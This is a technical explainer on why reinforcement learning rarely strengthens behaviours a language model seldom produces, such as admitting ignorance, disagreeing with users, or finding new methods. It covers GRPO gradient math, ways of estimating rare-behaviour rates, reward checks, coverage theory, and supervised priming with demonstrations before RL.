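# Training Signals for Behaviors a Language Model Almost Never Produces on Its Own

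## Why reinforcement learning misses behavior that a model rarely shows

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), given the text so far. It generates a response by drawing one token after another from these probabilities. Reinforcement learning (RL) is one of the main tools developers use to change how a model responds by adjusting these probabilities. In RL, the model generates responses, a scoring rule gives each one a number called the reward, and training makes the high-scoring responses more probable. RL can only score responses that the model generates, so if the model almost never shows a desired behavior, training may end without ever rewarding it.

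Three behaviors of this kind serve as running examples. The first is admitting ignorance instead of guessing. The second is disagreeing with a user who has said something false or wants praise for poor work. The third, and hardest, is finding a new idea, such as a method of solution that the model would not normally try. Most models can write "I don't know" but rarely do, while a new idea may be beyond their ability. A developer who tries to train any of the three by reward alone first faces the same problem, which is that the model rarely produces the behavior and so is rarely rewarded for it.

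### The stages of training

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical recent sequence for an open model: 7.1 trillion tokens of pretraining, then about 100 billion tokens weighted toward science and reasoning, then an extension to long documents. The resulting model continues text fluently, but it needs post-training to become a useful assistant.

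Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to predict the tokens of example responses. Example responses that a person or another model wrote for this purpose are called demonstrations. Preference tuning on pairs of better and worse responses often follows, and then reinforcement learning (RL). In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on failed RL runs, Verma (2026) says that SFT supplies form, preference tuning supplies taste as measured by a learned judge, and RL supplies judgment as measured by a program, for instance one that runs unit tests or checks for an exact answer match. He advises getting SFT right before trying RL.

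SFT and RL also differ in where their training text comes from. Researchers call the model a policy when they view it as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Text is on-policy if the current version of the model being trained generated it, and off-policy if it came from people, other models or older versions of the model. SFT on demonstrations uses off-policy text, while standard RL uses on-policy text.

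### One GRPO update

Much of the research on training language models with RL uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for a mathematics model. For each update, the trainer takes a prompt, such as a mathematics problem, and samples a group of complete responses, called rollouts, from the current policy. Suppose one rollout in a group of eight reaches the right answer. A checking program gives that rollout a reward of 1 and the other seven a reward of 0.

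The mean reward is 0.125. Subtracting it leaves +0.875 for the success and −0.125 for each failure. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, here 0.354, which gives advantages of +2.47 and −0.35. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the successful rollout and lowers the probability of those in the other seven, in proportion to the advantages. The trainer then takes new prompts and samples again from the changed policy.

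Two mechanisms keep the policy from changing too quickly. Clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set ratio in one round. A KL penalty, which some trainers leave out, keeps the model's distribution close to that of a reference model, usually the SFT model.

Older methods trained a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO instead uses the mean reward of a group of rollouts from the same prompt, which saves a lot of memory. But it also means the model learns from a prompt only when its rollouts earn different rewards.

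### When the behavior is not in the batch

Suppose a model admits ignorance in 0.1% of its rollouts on questions it cannot answer. This share is the behavior rate. The chance that a group of eight rollouts contains at least one admission is 1 − 0.999⁸, or about 0.8%. With groups of 64, the size used in *DeepSeekMath*, the chance rises to 6.2%. A 50% chance requires a group of 693.

If nothing else separates the rollouts in a group, they all earn the same reward, so every advantage is zero. This is a zero-variance group. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, gives the probability that a group of G rollouts has zero variance as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the probability that the model solves the prompt. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the reward part of the training objective is constant for such a group, so its gradient is zero. If there is a KL penalty, it still pulls the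 model back toward where it started. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested this on 190 mathematics problems, each of which a small model had solved in either all or none of 512 tries. When a model was trained on these problems, the KL term dominated the updates.

Unlike with mathematics problems, a group can have unequal rewards even when the target behavior never appears in it. For example, a group may contain no admission of ignorance, but some of its guesses may happen to be right and earn more reward. The gradient then only makes those lucky guesses more likely.

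Large batches help somewhat. The training system *DAPO* (2025) used 512 prompts per step with 16 rollouts each, or 8,192 rollouts in all. A behavior with a rate of 0.1% would turn up in about eight of them if it were spread evenly over the prompts, and a lone success in a group gets a large advantage. In practice, though, success rates bunch at the extremes, with many prompts on which the model nearly always fails and many on which it nearly always succeeds. When Koyluoglu trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on competition mathematics, 62% of groups had zero reward variance with 4 rollouts per prompt, 48% with 8, 37% with 16 and 31% with 32. Each doubling of the number of rollouts removed only about a fifth of these groups.

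### When the exact gradient is too small

One might think that this is purely a matter of luck in sampling, and that a trainer with unlimited rollouts would have no problem. That is not so. Take a policy that chooses among a few whole responses. Each response has a score, its logit, and a formula called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, analyze how the average reward depends on each logit in this setting. The exact gradient for a response's logit is

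p × (r − r̄)

where p is the response's probability, r its reward and r̄ the average reward over all responses. The second factor is the advantage. The first is there because a response contributes to the average reward only as often as it occurs. An excellent response with a tiny p therefore gets a tiny push, even with no sampling noise at all.

A case with two responses shows how much this matters. The rare response earns 1 and the common one earns 0, so the average reward is simply p. The rare response's logit rises at the rate p(1 − p), and the common response's logit falls at the same rate. The gap between them widens at 2p(1 − p). Since each unit of gap moves the probability by p(1 − p), the behavior rate grows at

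dp/dt = 2p²(1 − p)²

with a learning rate of 1. At a rate of 10% this speed is about 8,000 times what it is at 0.1%. Integrating gives the time until the rare response makes up half of all responses: about 6.6 units from a start of 10%, and about 506 from a start of 0.1%.

| Behavior rate at the start | Groups of eight that contain the behavior | Time to reach 50% with the exact gradient |
|---|---|---|
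| 10% | 57% | 6.6 |
| 1% | 7.7% | 54 |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 506 |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 5,009 |

About 452 of the 506 units go into raising the behavior rate from 0.1% to 1%, so a method that does only that saves most of the time. This is why the methods in later sections concentrate on raising the rate before RL starts or early in it.

There are good reasons not to rely on the exact figures in a real run.

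GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. With groups of eight, this makes the average push toward a very rare success about two and a half times larger, though still proportional to p. Optimizers such as AdamW, which *DAPO* used, also rescale small gradients, so the effect of that push depends on its size relative to the other gradients in the batch. A network's responses also share parameters instead of each having a separate logit, so training on one prompt can raise or lower the behavior rate on another.

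The slowness also depends on the kind of gradient. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, point out that under a natural gradient, which measures steps by how far they move the probabilities, the probability itself grows at the rate p × (r − r̄), rather than its logit. In the example above, the climb from 0.1% to 50% would then take 6.9 units instead of 506. The logit formula therefore describes ordinary gradient training, not learning from reward in general. A natural gradient doesn't solve the sampling problem, though, because it still needs a rollout that shows the behavior.

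Reinforcement learning has even more trouble with a rare response when a more common one earns almost as much reward. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) gives an example with three responses, which have rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1 and starting probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94%. The second-best response's logit initially rises more than four times as fast as the best one's, because the second-best response is five times as common and its reward is almost as high. The policy therefore shifts toward the second-best response, and ordinary gradient ascent needs over 7,000 iterations to move away from it. Mei and colleagues had shown in 2020 that the policy converges quickly if the best response starts at 5% and the second-best at 1%. The same problem could arise when a model should plainly contradict a user, if a vague hedge earns nearly as much reward and is more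 common, so that training reinforces the hedge first.

Clipping also slows the growth of rare behavior, but to a lesser degree. *DAPO* notes that with the usual setting, training stops rewarding a token at 1% probability for rising above 1.2% in one round, while a token at 90% can rise without reaching the limit. Growth of 20% per round would still take a token from 0.1% to 50% in about 35 rounds, so clipping alone does not explain why rare behavior stays rare.

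### Why demonstrations avoid the small factor

*DeepSeekMath* writes SFT and RL in a common form. Both methods take responses from a source and make each one more or less probable according to its weight. In RL the source is the policy, which is where the factor p comes from. In SFT the source is a fixed set of examples, each with a weight of 1, so a demonstrated response appears in training as often as the developer includes it, however improbable the model finds it.

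In the example with two responses, the rare response's logit then rises at the rate 1 − p, which is close to 1 when p is tiny. Its probability rises from 0.1% to 50% in about 4 units of time.

Off-policy text also has drawbacks. *DeepSeekMath* compared fine-tuning a model on correct answers sampled from its SFT version with fine-tuning it on correct answers sampled afresh as it changed. The two methods did about equally well early on, but the fresh answers later gave clearly better results, probably because the old samples resembled the current policy less and less. So a developer has some reason to want text that contains the behavior and that the model would itself produce, but when the behavior is rare, little text meets both conditions.

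### Why the likelier of two good responses wins

So far we have assumed that the rare response is better than its rivals, but often it is only as good. Barzdukas and colleagues prove two results for a policy that mixes fixed components and is trained with the exact gradient. The probability of any component with less than the best reward goes to zero. Among components that share the best reward, the ratio of the more likely component's probability to the less likely one's keeps growing. This "rich-get-richer" effect follows from the formula, because when advantages are equal, the component with the larger p gets the larger update, which increases its p further.

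The effect can be large. Suppose two responses both earn a reward of 1 and start with probabilities of 10% and 1%, while a third earns 0 and starts at 89%. By the time the third has fallen to 10%, the same equations put the first at about 89% and the second at about 1.1%. Training has greatly increased the average reward, but the rarer good response is almost as rare as before. The reward doesn't reflect any preference the developer may have between the two good responses. An unintended way of earning reward can also benefit in this way if it starts out more common than the intended one.

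The research group Geodesic simulated reinforcement learning with finite samples. When two equally good responses start out equally likely, each run still drifts toward one of them, depending on which the policy happens to sample early. Small batches with large steps make the outcomes vary more between runs. Geodesic warns that results from toy models do not prove the same happens in language models.

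Other assumptions give a milder result. In the theoretical setting of *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025), each correct response gains probability in proportion to its initial probability. The absolute gap between a common and a rare correct response therefore widens, but their ratio stays the same. The natural gradient also preserves this ratio. The rare response does not catch up in any of these analyses.

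Barzdukas and colleagues provide some evidence from an actual language model. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on questions with year labels. In 80% of the training mixture, the model answered only questions labeled 2024 and refused later ones; in 15% it answered through 2025, and in 5% through 2026. They then ran RL on the 2025 questions, where the last two behaviors earn the same reward. The model improved on 2025 questions but still underperformed on 2026 questions, as expected if the more common of these two behaviors displaced the other. This is not a clean test of the theorem, because the model would also leave most 2026 questions unanswered if RL merely preserved the three-to-one ratio between the two behaviors.

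### How common the problem is

In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-4B-Instruct on DAPO-MATH-17K, a set of about 17,000 competition problems from the *DAPO* project. With 32 attempts per problem and up to 16,000 tokens per attempt, the model produced a correct rollout for fewer than half of the problems. Koyluoglu gave the smaller Qwen3-1.7B eight attempts at each problem in a different pool of 37,970, and found that it failed every attempt on 34.3% of them and succeeded on every attempt on 17.1%. These figures can't be used to compare the models because the pools differ. Token limits also slightly inflate the counts of unsolved problems, because a rollout that reaches the limit before finishing counts as a failure. Stronger models solve more of these problems, but developers then move on to harder ones.

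A common remedy for wasted computation does not solve this problem. *DAPO* drops every group whose rollouts are all correct or all incorrect and samples more until the batch is full. Adding this step raised its score on a competition exam from 42 to 50, but as Qu and colleagues observe, the step explicitly discards the problems that the model cannot yet solve.

RL mostly improves behavior that was already frequent. Koyluoglu tested trained models on 500 held-out problems with 16 attempts each. Most of the problems that became solvable in all 16 attempts were ones that the untrained model had already solved 12 to 15 times. The trained models also solved about 36 problems that the untrained model never had. But two runs with the same settings differed on about 32 such problems, so most of that gain is chance. Much of the limit on what RL can improve comes from the starting model's coverage,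 which is how much probability it gives to good responses.

### Rare, absent and punished behavior

A developer who sees no instance of a behavior in training could be facing any of three situations, and they call for different remedies.

The model may produce the behavior only now and then, in which case RL can work once it has samples. In a small experiment with a single hard problem, Qu and colleagues often saw no reward until one rollout succeeded by luck, after which the model learned the solution quickly. On their full set of hard problems, ordinary RL produced some reward on about 6% when training ran long enough. Sampling more rollouts helps directly, as does anything that makes the behavior more frequent.

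The behavior may be absent in practice. A softmax never gives a response a probability of exactly zero, but the probability can be too low for the response to appear in any feasible number of rollouts. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) asked a model with 1.5 billion parameters to find a path through a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten nodes each, a task on which the model initially never sampled a correct answer. They tried ordinary RL and three methods meant to do better with scarce rewards, by scoring intermediate steps or encouraging varied attempts. All four ended with a success rate of zero. All four succeeded on a graph with three short branches, where the model started with a success rate of about 20%. Like ordinary RL, the other three methods needed some initial success to build on. When a behavior is absent, that success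 has to come from another source, such as demonstrations, hints or easier tasks.

The reward may also penalize the behavior. Suppose a grader gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, and the model's guesses are right 20% of the time. Admitting ignorance gets a reward of 0 while the average reward is close to 0.2, so its advantage is negative and each update makes it less likely. The behavior may then be rare because training has already been removing it. More rollouts would only remove it faster, so the developer has to change the reward before trying to get the model to sample the behavior more often.

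## Before training: measuring the behavior and checking the reward

Before training starts, a developer can use a few thousand rollouts and a set of hand-written examples to find out which of these situations applies. This takes few resources compared with an RL run.

### Estimating the behavior rate

Developers can estimate the behavior rate by collecting prompts on which the model should show the behavior, sampling many rollouts and counting how many show it. The sampling settings should match those of the planned RL run. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, can miss behaviors that appear under sampling. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to 1.6% of the requests under greedy decoding, but gave at least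 one harmful response to 74% of them when sampled 10,000 times per request. Developers want to remove this behavior, but the same statistics apply to behaviors they want to add.

Finding no instance of the behavior only puts an upper limit on its rate. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent rollouts all miss it is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the upper limit at 95% confidence, which is about 3/n. Zero hits in 128 rollouts therefore allow a rate of up to 2.3%. At that rate, 17% of GRPO groups of eight would contain the behavior, and ordinary RL might well work. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 rollouts without a hit. The limit applies to the average rate over similar prompts if each rollout uses a different random prompt, but only to the rate on a single prompt if all the rollouts use the same one.

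An estimate based on only a few hits is also very uncertain. Two hits in 128 rollouts give an estimated rate of 1.6%, and the usual interval of two standard errors on either side runs from below zero to 3.7%. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses the Wilson interval for direct sampling. This interval never goes below zero, and here it runs from 0.4% to 5.5%. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) proposes a Bayesian alternative that gives a probability distribution over the unknown success rate and remains informative with few trials.

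RL needs at least one success per group, so a second figure is useful. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent rollouts succeeds. When k is the group size, it gives the share of groups that will contain a success. The standard estimator takes n rollouts on a prompt, of which c succeed:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of size-k subsets of the n rollouts that contain no success. With two successes in 128 rollouts, the estimate of pass@8 is 12.2%. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) recommends an n of at least two to four times k.

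The developer applies the formula to each prompt separately and then averages the results, as *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) does for benchmark tasks. Pooling all the rollouts first can make the estimate badly wrong. Suppose the model shows the behavior half the time on one prompt in ten and never on the rest. The pooled rate is 5%, and applying the formula to that rate gives an estimate that 34% of groups of eight will contain a success, when only about 10% will.

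Short token limits can also make a behavior look absent. For this reason, Qu and colleagues let rollouts run to completion, up to 32,000 tokens, when they sorted problems by difficulty. They found that problems that look hard only under a short limit often pose little challenge in training, because the model learns to shorten its reasoning. A developer who overlooks this could collect demonstrations when a larger limit would have been enough.

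The classifier that counts the hits can also make a rare behavior look more common than it is. If it wrongly flags 0.5% of ordinary rollouts, a true rate of 0.1% will look like 0.6%, and five out of six hits will be false. There are so few hits that someone can read them all.

### Asking for the behavior in the prompt

The next test is to add an instruction, such as "If you don't know, say so" or "Point out any mistake in the user's claim", and measure again. If the rate jumps, the model is able to produce the behavior but rarely does so unprompted. If the rate stays near zero, the model probably lacks the ability. It's worth trying several wordings before concluding that it does, since Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful response by orders of magnitude.

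The developer also needs to measure how often the behavior appears where it would be wrong. Suppose an instruction raises admissions of ignorance from 0.1% to 60% on questions that the model can't answer, but also to 55% on questions that it can. The model now says it doesn't know almost regardless of whether it does, so most of the ability is still missing. Similarly, a model told to disagree may also dispute true statements, and a model told to try an unusual method may stop solving the problem.

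If the model can produce the behavior when instructed but rarely does otherwise, it can write its own training text, and training has to teach it to respond the same way without the instruction. If the model lacks the ability, even prompted samples contain little worth reinforcing, so the developer has to bring in outside information or build the ability through easier tasks.

A model that almost never solves a problem may still be able to do most of the work once it has one key idea. In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a model on five mathematics problems that it almost never solved in 512 attempts, giving it openings of different lengths from a correct solution. Accuracy stayed near zero until the opening included a key step, such as naming the right lemma, and then rose sharply.

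### Estimating rates too low to count

Sampling a model n times and counting how often a behavior appears doesn't work when the behavior's rate is far below 1/n. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) points out that the sample average is then almost always zero, so it can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

How much this matters depends on the size of the planned run. A run of 1,000 steps with 8,192 rollouts each, the batch size in *DAPO*, samples about 8 million responses. A behavior with a rate of 10⁻⁵ would appear about 80 times, while one with a rate of 10⁻⁸ would probably never appear. It is therefore worth some effort to estimate rates between roughly 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁷. Below that range, the behavior is effectively absent and the exact rate hardly matters.

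The method that needs the least compute is to write a good reference response, run the model over it once and read off the probability of each token. The product of these is the probability of that exact response. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this probability as a proxy for harmful behavior. They warned that it may not reflect how often the model shows the behavior, because many other wordings would also count. For long responses, the probability of one wording can be far lower than the probability of the behavior. A 200-token response in which each token has a probability of 70% has a total probability of about 10⁻³¹, even if the model often writes something equivalent.

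The individual token probabilities are more useful than their product. If the first word of a contradiction has a probability of 0.01% but the later words are likely once it appears, training mainly has to make that first word more likely. If the probabilities are low throughout, the content is probably unfamiliar to the model.

For a short, fixed phrase, these probabilities can replace counting. The developer samples the model's reasoning, records the probability of "I don't know" at the point where the answer begins, and averages over the samples. Fifty samples can reveal a rate of 0.01% because each contributes a probability instead of a yes or no, but they can still miss an admission that depends on a rare line of reasoning.

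Importance sampling handles longer and more varied responses. The developer draws responses from an altered model that shows the behavior more often, then corrects for the alteration:

rate ≈ average of [p(y) / q(y)] × [1 if response y shows the behavior, otherwise 0]

Here p is the original model's probability for the response and q is the altered model's. Angell and colleagues altered models by adding a vector to their internal activations. They matched the accuracy of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The method also worked for estimating rates of sycophancy and hallucination. They mention prompting as another way to alter the model. This is convenient for a developer who already has an instruction that elicits the behavior, because they can sample with the instruction and then compute each response's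 probability with and without it.

These estimates can be wrong because the correction is a product over all tokens, so small differences between the two models compound and a few responses can dominate the average (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, 2026). If the altered model rarely produces one form of the behavior, the estimate may also miss most of that form's contribution. Angell and colleagues reduced the error by generating only the opening tokens with the altered model and the rest with the original.

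Several such methods are also circular, because they need examples of the rare behavior before they can estimate its rate. Yang and colleagues avoided this by training a copy of the model toward the behavior with a smoother substitute signal. They estimated probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹ in models of up to 2.6 billion parameters. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs no altered model. It pauses generation at intervals, groups the partial responses by how promising they look, and uses more of the remaining samples on promising but rare groups. It weights each partial response so that the final estimate stays unbiased.

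These figures are best treated as order-of-magnitude estimates. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that, in tests on small models, some estimators collapse to zero on the rarest outputs while others overestimate their probability. The samples may be more useful than the estimate, since any that show the behavior could later serve as training examples.

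A behavior that is rare on average may still be common on a few prompts, and RL could start with those. Jones and colleagues developed a way to forecast how high the rate goes in a larger pool of prompts. If p is the highest rate in the pool, their model of the upper tail multiplies −log p by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the top tenth of prompts have rates above 0.1% and the top hundredth have rates above 1%. Then −log p falls by a third at each step, so the method forecasts rates above 4.6% for the top thousandth and above 13% for the top ten-thousandth. When they used 900 queries to forecast risks at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. The method fits its line to only the ten highest rates, so it is sensitive to which prompts are in the sample.

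### Scoring examples with the actual grader

To check whether the reward penalizes the behavior, the developer writes a few dozen good examples of it and scores them with the same reward that training will use, including any length penalty or format check. The developer also scores ordinary rollouts on the same prompts. An example's reward minus the rollouts' average reward is roughly the advantage the example would have had in training.

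If this is negative on most prompts, the reward has to change before training. The cause may be a grader that gives no credit for admitting ignorance, or preference data from people who like being agreed with.

Besides having a positive advantage, the examples should score clearly higher than the best common alternative, such as a vague hedge. Otherwise RL might reinforce that alternative first.

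The set should also include bad imitations, such as admissions of ignorance on easy questions, objections to true claims, and unusual methods that fail. If the grader scores these as highly as the good examples, the model may learn whichever is easier to sample. A learned grader's scores may also depend on the style of human writing. Scoring responses that the model wrote under the instruction, with the instruction removed, helps separate the effect of style from that of the behavior.

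A KL penalty can keep a behavior rare even when its reward looks large. If β is the weight of the penalty, the policy that maximizes reward minus penalty gives each response a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(r/β), where r is its reward. If the behavior earns 1 and everything else earns 0, the odds of the behavior grow by a factor of at most exp(1/β). From a starting rate of 0.1%, a β of 0.2 limits the final rate to 13%, however long training continues. With a β of 0.05, the limit is above 99.99%. GRPO's rescaling of rewards changes the exact figures, but the penalty is worth checking whenever β is large compared with the difference in reward.

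### Coverage and the cost of exploration

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, prove how the number of samples and reward queries RL needs depends on the starting model. In their framework, an algorithm can sample responses from the model and query the reward of any response it has sampled. They count samples and reward queries separately because a reward may require a human judge, while a sample needs only computation.

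Their coverage coefficient is

C = the largest value, over all prompts x and responses y, of π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)

where π_ref is the starting model and π* is the policy that maximizes reward minus the KL penalty. If π* gives a response a probability of 50% and the starting model gives it 0.1%, the ratio is 500. A small C means good coverage. Roughly, C is the number of responses one has to draw from the starting model before a high reward turns up by chance.

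Foster and colleagues show that, in the worst case, an algorithm needs on the order of C samples, up to a limit that depends on the KL penalty and the number of parameters. It can avoid this only by querying the rewards of a fixed fraction of all possible responses, which is infeasible for text. Their proof uses a problem with one good response among useless ones. Adjusting the policy makes the good response likely only once the parameters point almost exactly at it. The algorithm must therefore either search the parameters blindly, which takes time exponential in their number, or draw about C samples from the starting model.

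However, more computation can reduce the amount of feedback needed. The SpannerSampling algorithm draws many pairs of responses from the starting model but collects rewards only for pairs that differ enough from those already scored. It then fits a reward model and uses that model to filter further samples. The number of rewards it needs does not grow with C, although the number of samples does. A developer with expensive graders can therefore grade only a small share of the samples, but poor coverage still increases the computation required.

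Training can take far less computation if the algorithm can restart from partial responses. Suppose the best policy doubles the probability of each of 20 tokens. The ratio of the new probability to the old is then 2²⁰, or about a million, for the whole response, but only 2 for each token. Foster and colleagues give a second algorithm whose computation depends on the ratio per token. It requires a stronger assumption about the form of the best policy, but their result gives a theoretical reason to start the model partway through a solution.

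Another of their theorems now needs a new proof. It states that methods which explore only through changes to the training objective, such as exploration bonuses, cannot be efficient in both feedback and computation. The proof assumes a randomized form of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that a logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. Aaronson (2026), in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category*, reports that an OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with an algorithm whose running time grows roughly as exp(n/√log n). The theorem's conclusion may still be true, and the lower bound on samples does not depend on the hypothesis.

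The theory simplifies a great deal. Its algorithms apply to policies like a network whose last layer is the only part trained, and C is a worst case over all prompts and responses. In a real model, success on one prompt can make success on another more likely. The lower bound also covers only algorithms that sample their responses from the model. Demonstrations and hints add outside information, so the bound need not hold for methods that use them.

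| Finding | Candidate methods |
|---|---|
| Good examples score below ordinary answers | Change the reward first |
| Many rollouts reach the token limit | Raise the limit and measure again |
| The behavior appears in a useful share of groups, and the reward favors it | Ordinary RL, perhaps with larger groups |
| The behavior is rare, but common and well judged when the prompt asks for it | Prompted or rewritten samples, self-distillation |
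| The behavior is rare even on request, but turns up in thousands of rollouts | Extra weight on rare successes, exploration bonuses |
| The model succeeds only from a partial solution or on easier versions | Partial solutions, a curriculum |
| The model fails even with such help | Demonstrations, or a stronger starting model |

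## Supplying examples: training on demonstrations first

When a model produces a behavior too rarely for reinforcement learning to reinforce it, the most direct remedy is to write examples and train the model on them first. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of post-training methods, calls supervised fine-tuning essential when a model cannot efficiently produce successful samples.

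### Why the push does not shrink

SFT minimizes −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the example's next token. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) gives the gradient of this loss with respect to the logits as the model's probabilities minus a vector with a 1 at the target token and zeros elsewhere. A training step therefore pushes the target's logit up in proportion to 1 − p and every other logit down in proportion to that token's probability. When p is 0.1%, the push on the target is 0.999. RL's average push on a response that rare is at most 0.001 if rewards run from 0 to 1.

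This is why, in the earlier example with two responses, SFT needed about 4 units of time while RL needed 506. Each tenfold drop in the starting rate multiplies RL's time by roughly ten but adds only a little over one unit to SFT's time.

*On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) derives the same contrast from the other direction, by rewriting SFT as RL on the model's own samples. The reward is 1 for reproducing the example exactly and 0 otherwise. Each sample is weighted by 1/p, where p is the model's probability of producing it. This weight cancels the factor p that makes ordinary RL slow, but it becomes very large when p is very small. The paper attributes SFT's tendency to overfit improbable examples to these large weights.

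The formula applies separately to each token of an example. Suppose a demonstration contradicts the user, and the model gives the first token a probability of 0.01% but each later token about 90%. The first token then gets a push of nearly 1 and the later tokens about 0.1 each, so training concentrates on the decision to disagree. But if the whole demonstration is in an unfamiliar style, improbable tokens occur throughout, and much of the training goes into copying the style.

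### Choosing the examples

Demonstrations can come from people, from a stronger model instructed to show the behavior, or from the model itself with some help. People can demonstrate behaviors that no available model shows, but their writing is usually the least like the model's own. Whatever the source, the examples have to score well under the reward that RL will use, or RL will remove what SFT taught.

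The share of examples that show the behavior matters too. Suppose a share s of the examples for a given kind of prompt shows the rare response and the rest show the common one. The average push on the rare response's logit is then

s(1 − p) − (1 − s)p = s − p

so its probability settles at s. With a share of 10%, about 57% of GRPO groups of eight would contain the behavior, which is plenty for RL to work with. The developer can therefore use SFT to make the behavior common enough to sample and let the reward decide how common it should finally be. This gives RL more say than training on the behavior alone, which pushes its probability toward 100% whether or not the reward would support that. In a real network the rate on new prompts may differ from s, so it's worth measuring again after SFT.

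The set also needs examples where the behavior would be wrong, such as direct answers to questions the model can answer and agreement with users who are right. Otherwise the model may learn to show the behavior even where it doesn't belong.

This preparation can be small. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) cut the usual SFT phase to 40% of its steps and 1% of its inputs, and RL then reached 96% of the reward it achieved after full SFT. Even this shorter phase greatly reduced the number of inputs on which rewards barely varied, which suggests that it helped by giving RL a usable gradient.

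### Priming a model to check its work

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, tested directly whether a missing behavior limits RL. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. One solution for the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4 and the target 32 is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

Two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, were trained for 250 steps with four rollouts per puzzle, using PPO, the method that GRPO simplifies. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0.1 for a correct format. Both models started with similarly low scores, but Qwen ended at about 60% and Llama at about 30%.

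Gandhi and colleagues had another model count four habits in Qwen's and Llama's responses: verification (checking intermediate results), backtracking (abandoning an approach that fails), setting subgoals, and backward chaining (working back from the target). Before RL, Qwen showed all four much more often than Llama, and its scores rose as verification and backtracking became more frequent. Llama rarely showed any of the habits throughout training. Even the much larger Llama-3.1-70B rarely backtracked.

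Qwen and Llama differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't show that the habits caused the gap. To test whether they did, Gandhi and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet solve 1,200 Countdown puzzles under instructions that required certain habits and forbade the others. They fine-tuned the small models on 1,000 of the solutions for five epochs (passes through the data) and then ran the same RL. When the examples included backtracking, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen's original result after RL.

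Two control datasets showed that longer responses alone were not enough. One contained empty reasoning, and the other contained placeholder tokens of matching length. Llama stayed at about 30–35% with both. Priming Qwen on empty reasoning made it worse, because the model stopped exploring the habits it already had.

Gandhi and colleagues also built a dataset of only Claude's wrong solutions that still showed the right habits. Llama did just as well after priming on these, probably because SFT only had to get Llama to use the habits, and RL could then reinforce the attempts in which they led to correct answers. Consistent with this, when the examples contained all four habits, RL strengthened backtracking and verification while the other two declined.

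This finding may not apply to every behavior, because it relies on a reliable answer checker in the RL stage and the evidence comes from one puzzle and small models. In a wrong example of admitting ignorance, the response is "I don't know" to a question the model can answer, so training on it teaches the behavior in the wrong circumstances. RL will not correct that mistake unless the reward penalizes it.

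The demonstrations need not come from the task being trained. Gandhi and colleagues also searched OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, for documents that showed the four habits. Backtracking and verification were infrequent even there. The researchers rewrote the documents they found into a question, a line of thought and an answer, and made a control set of the same size, 8.3 million tokens, from documents with little sign of the habits. Llama caught up with Qwen after training on the first set followed by RL on Countdown, but improved little after training on the control set.

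### When to stop

*What Broke & Why* recommends moving on to RL when the SFT loss flattens. In its example, the loss fell from 1.286 to 0.307, and the share of tokens the model predicted correctly rose from 75.4% to 93.3%.

Several experiments suggest that SFT can run too long before RL begins. *SignalReasoner* (2026) trained a small model on signal-processing mathematics and got noticeably worse accuracy when RL started from the final SFT checkpoint than from an earlier one. The paper's explanation is that long SFT had reduced entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens, and so left RL fewer alternatives to explore. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) trained agents to navigate screens and started RL after one to five epochs of SFT. The model with one epoch of SFT had lower rewards at first, but it learned faster and ended with the highest reward.

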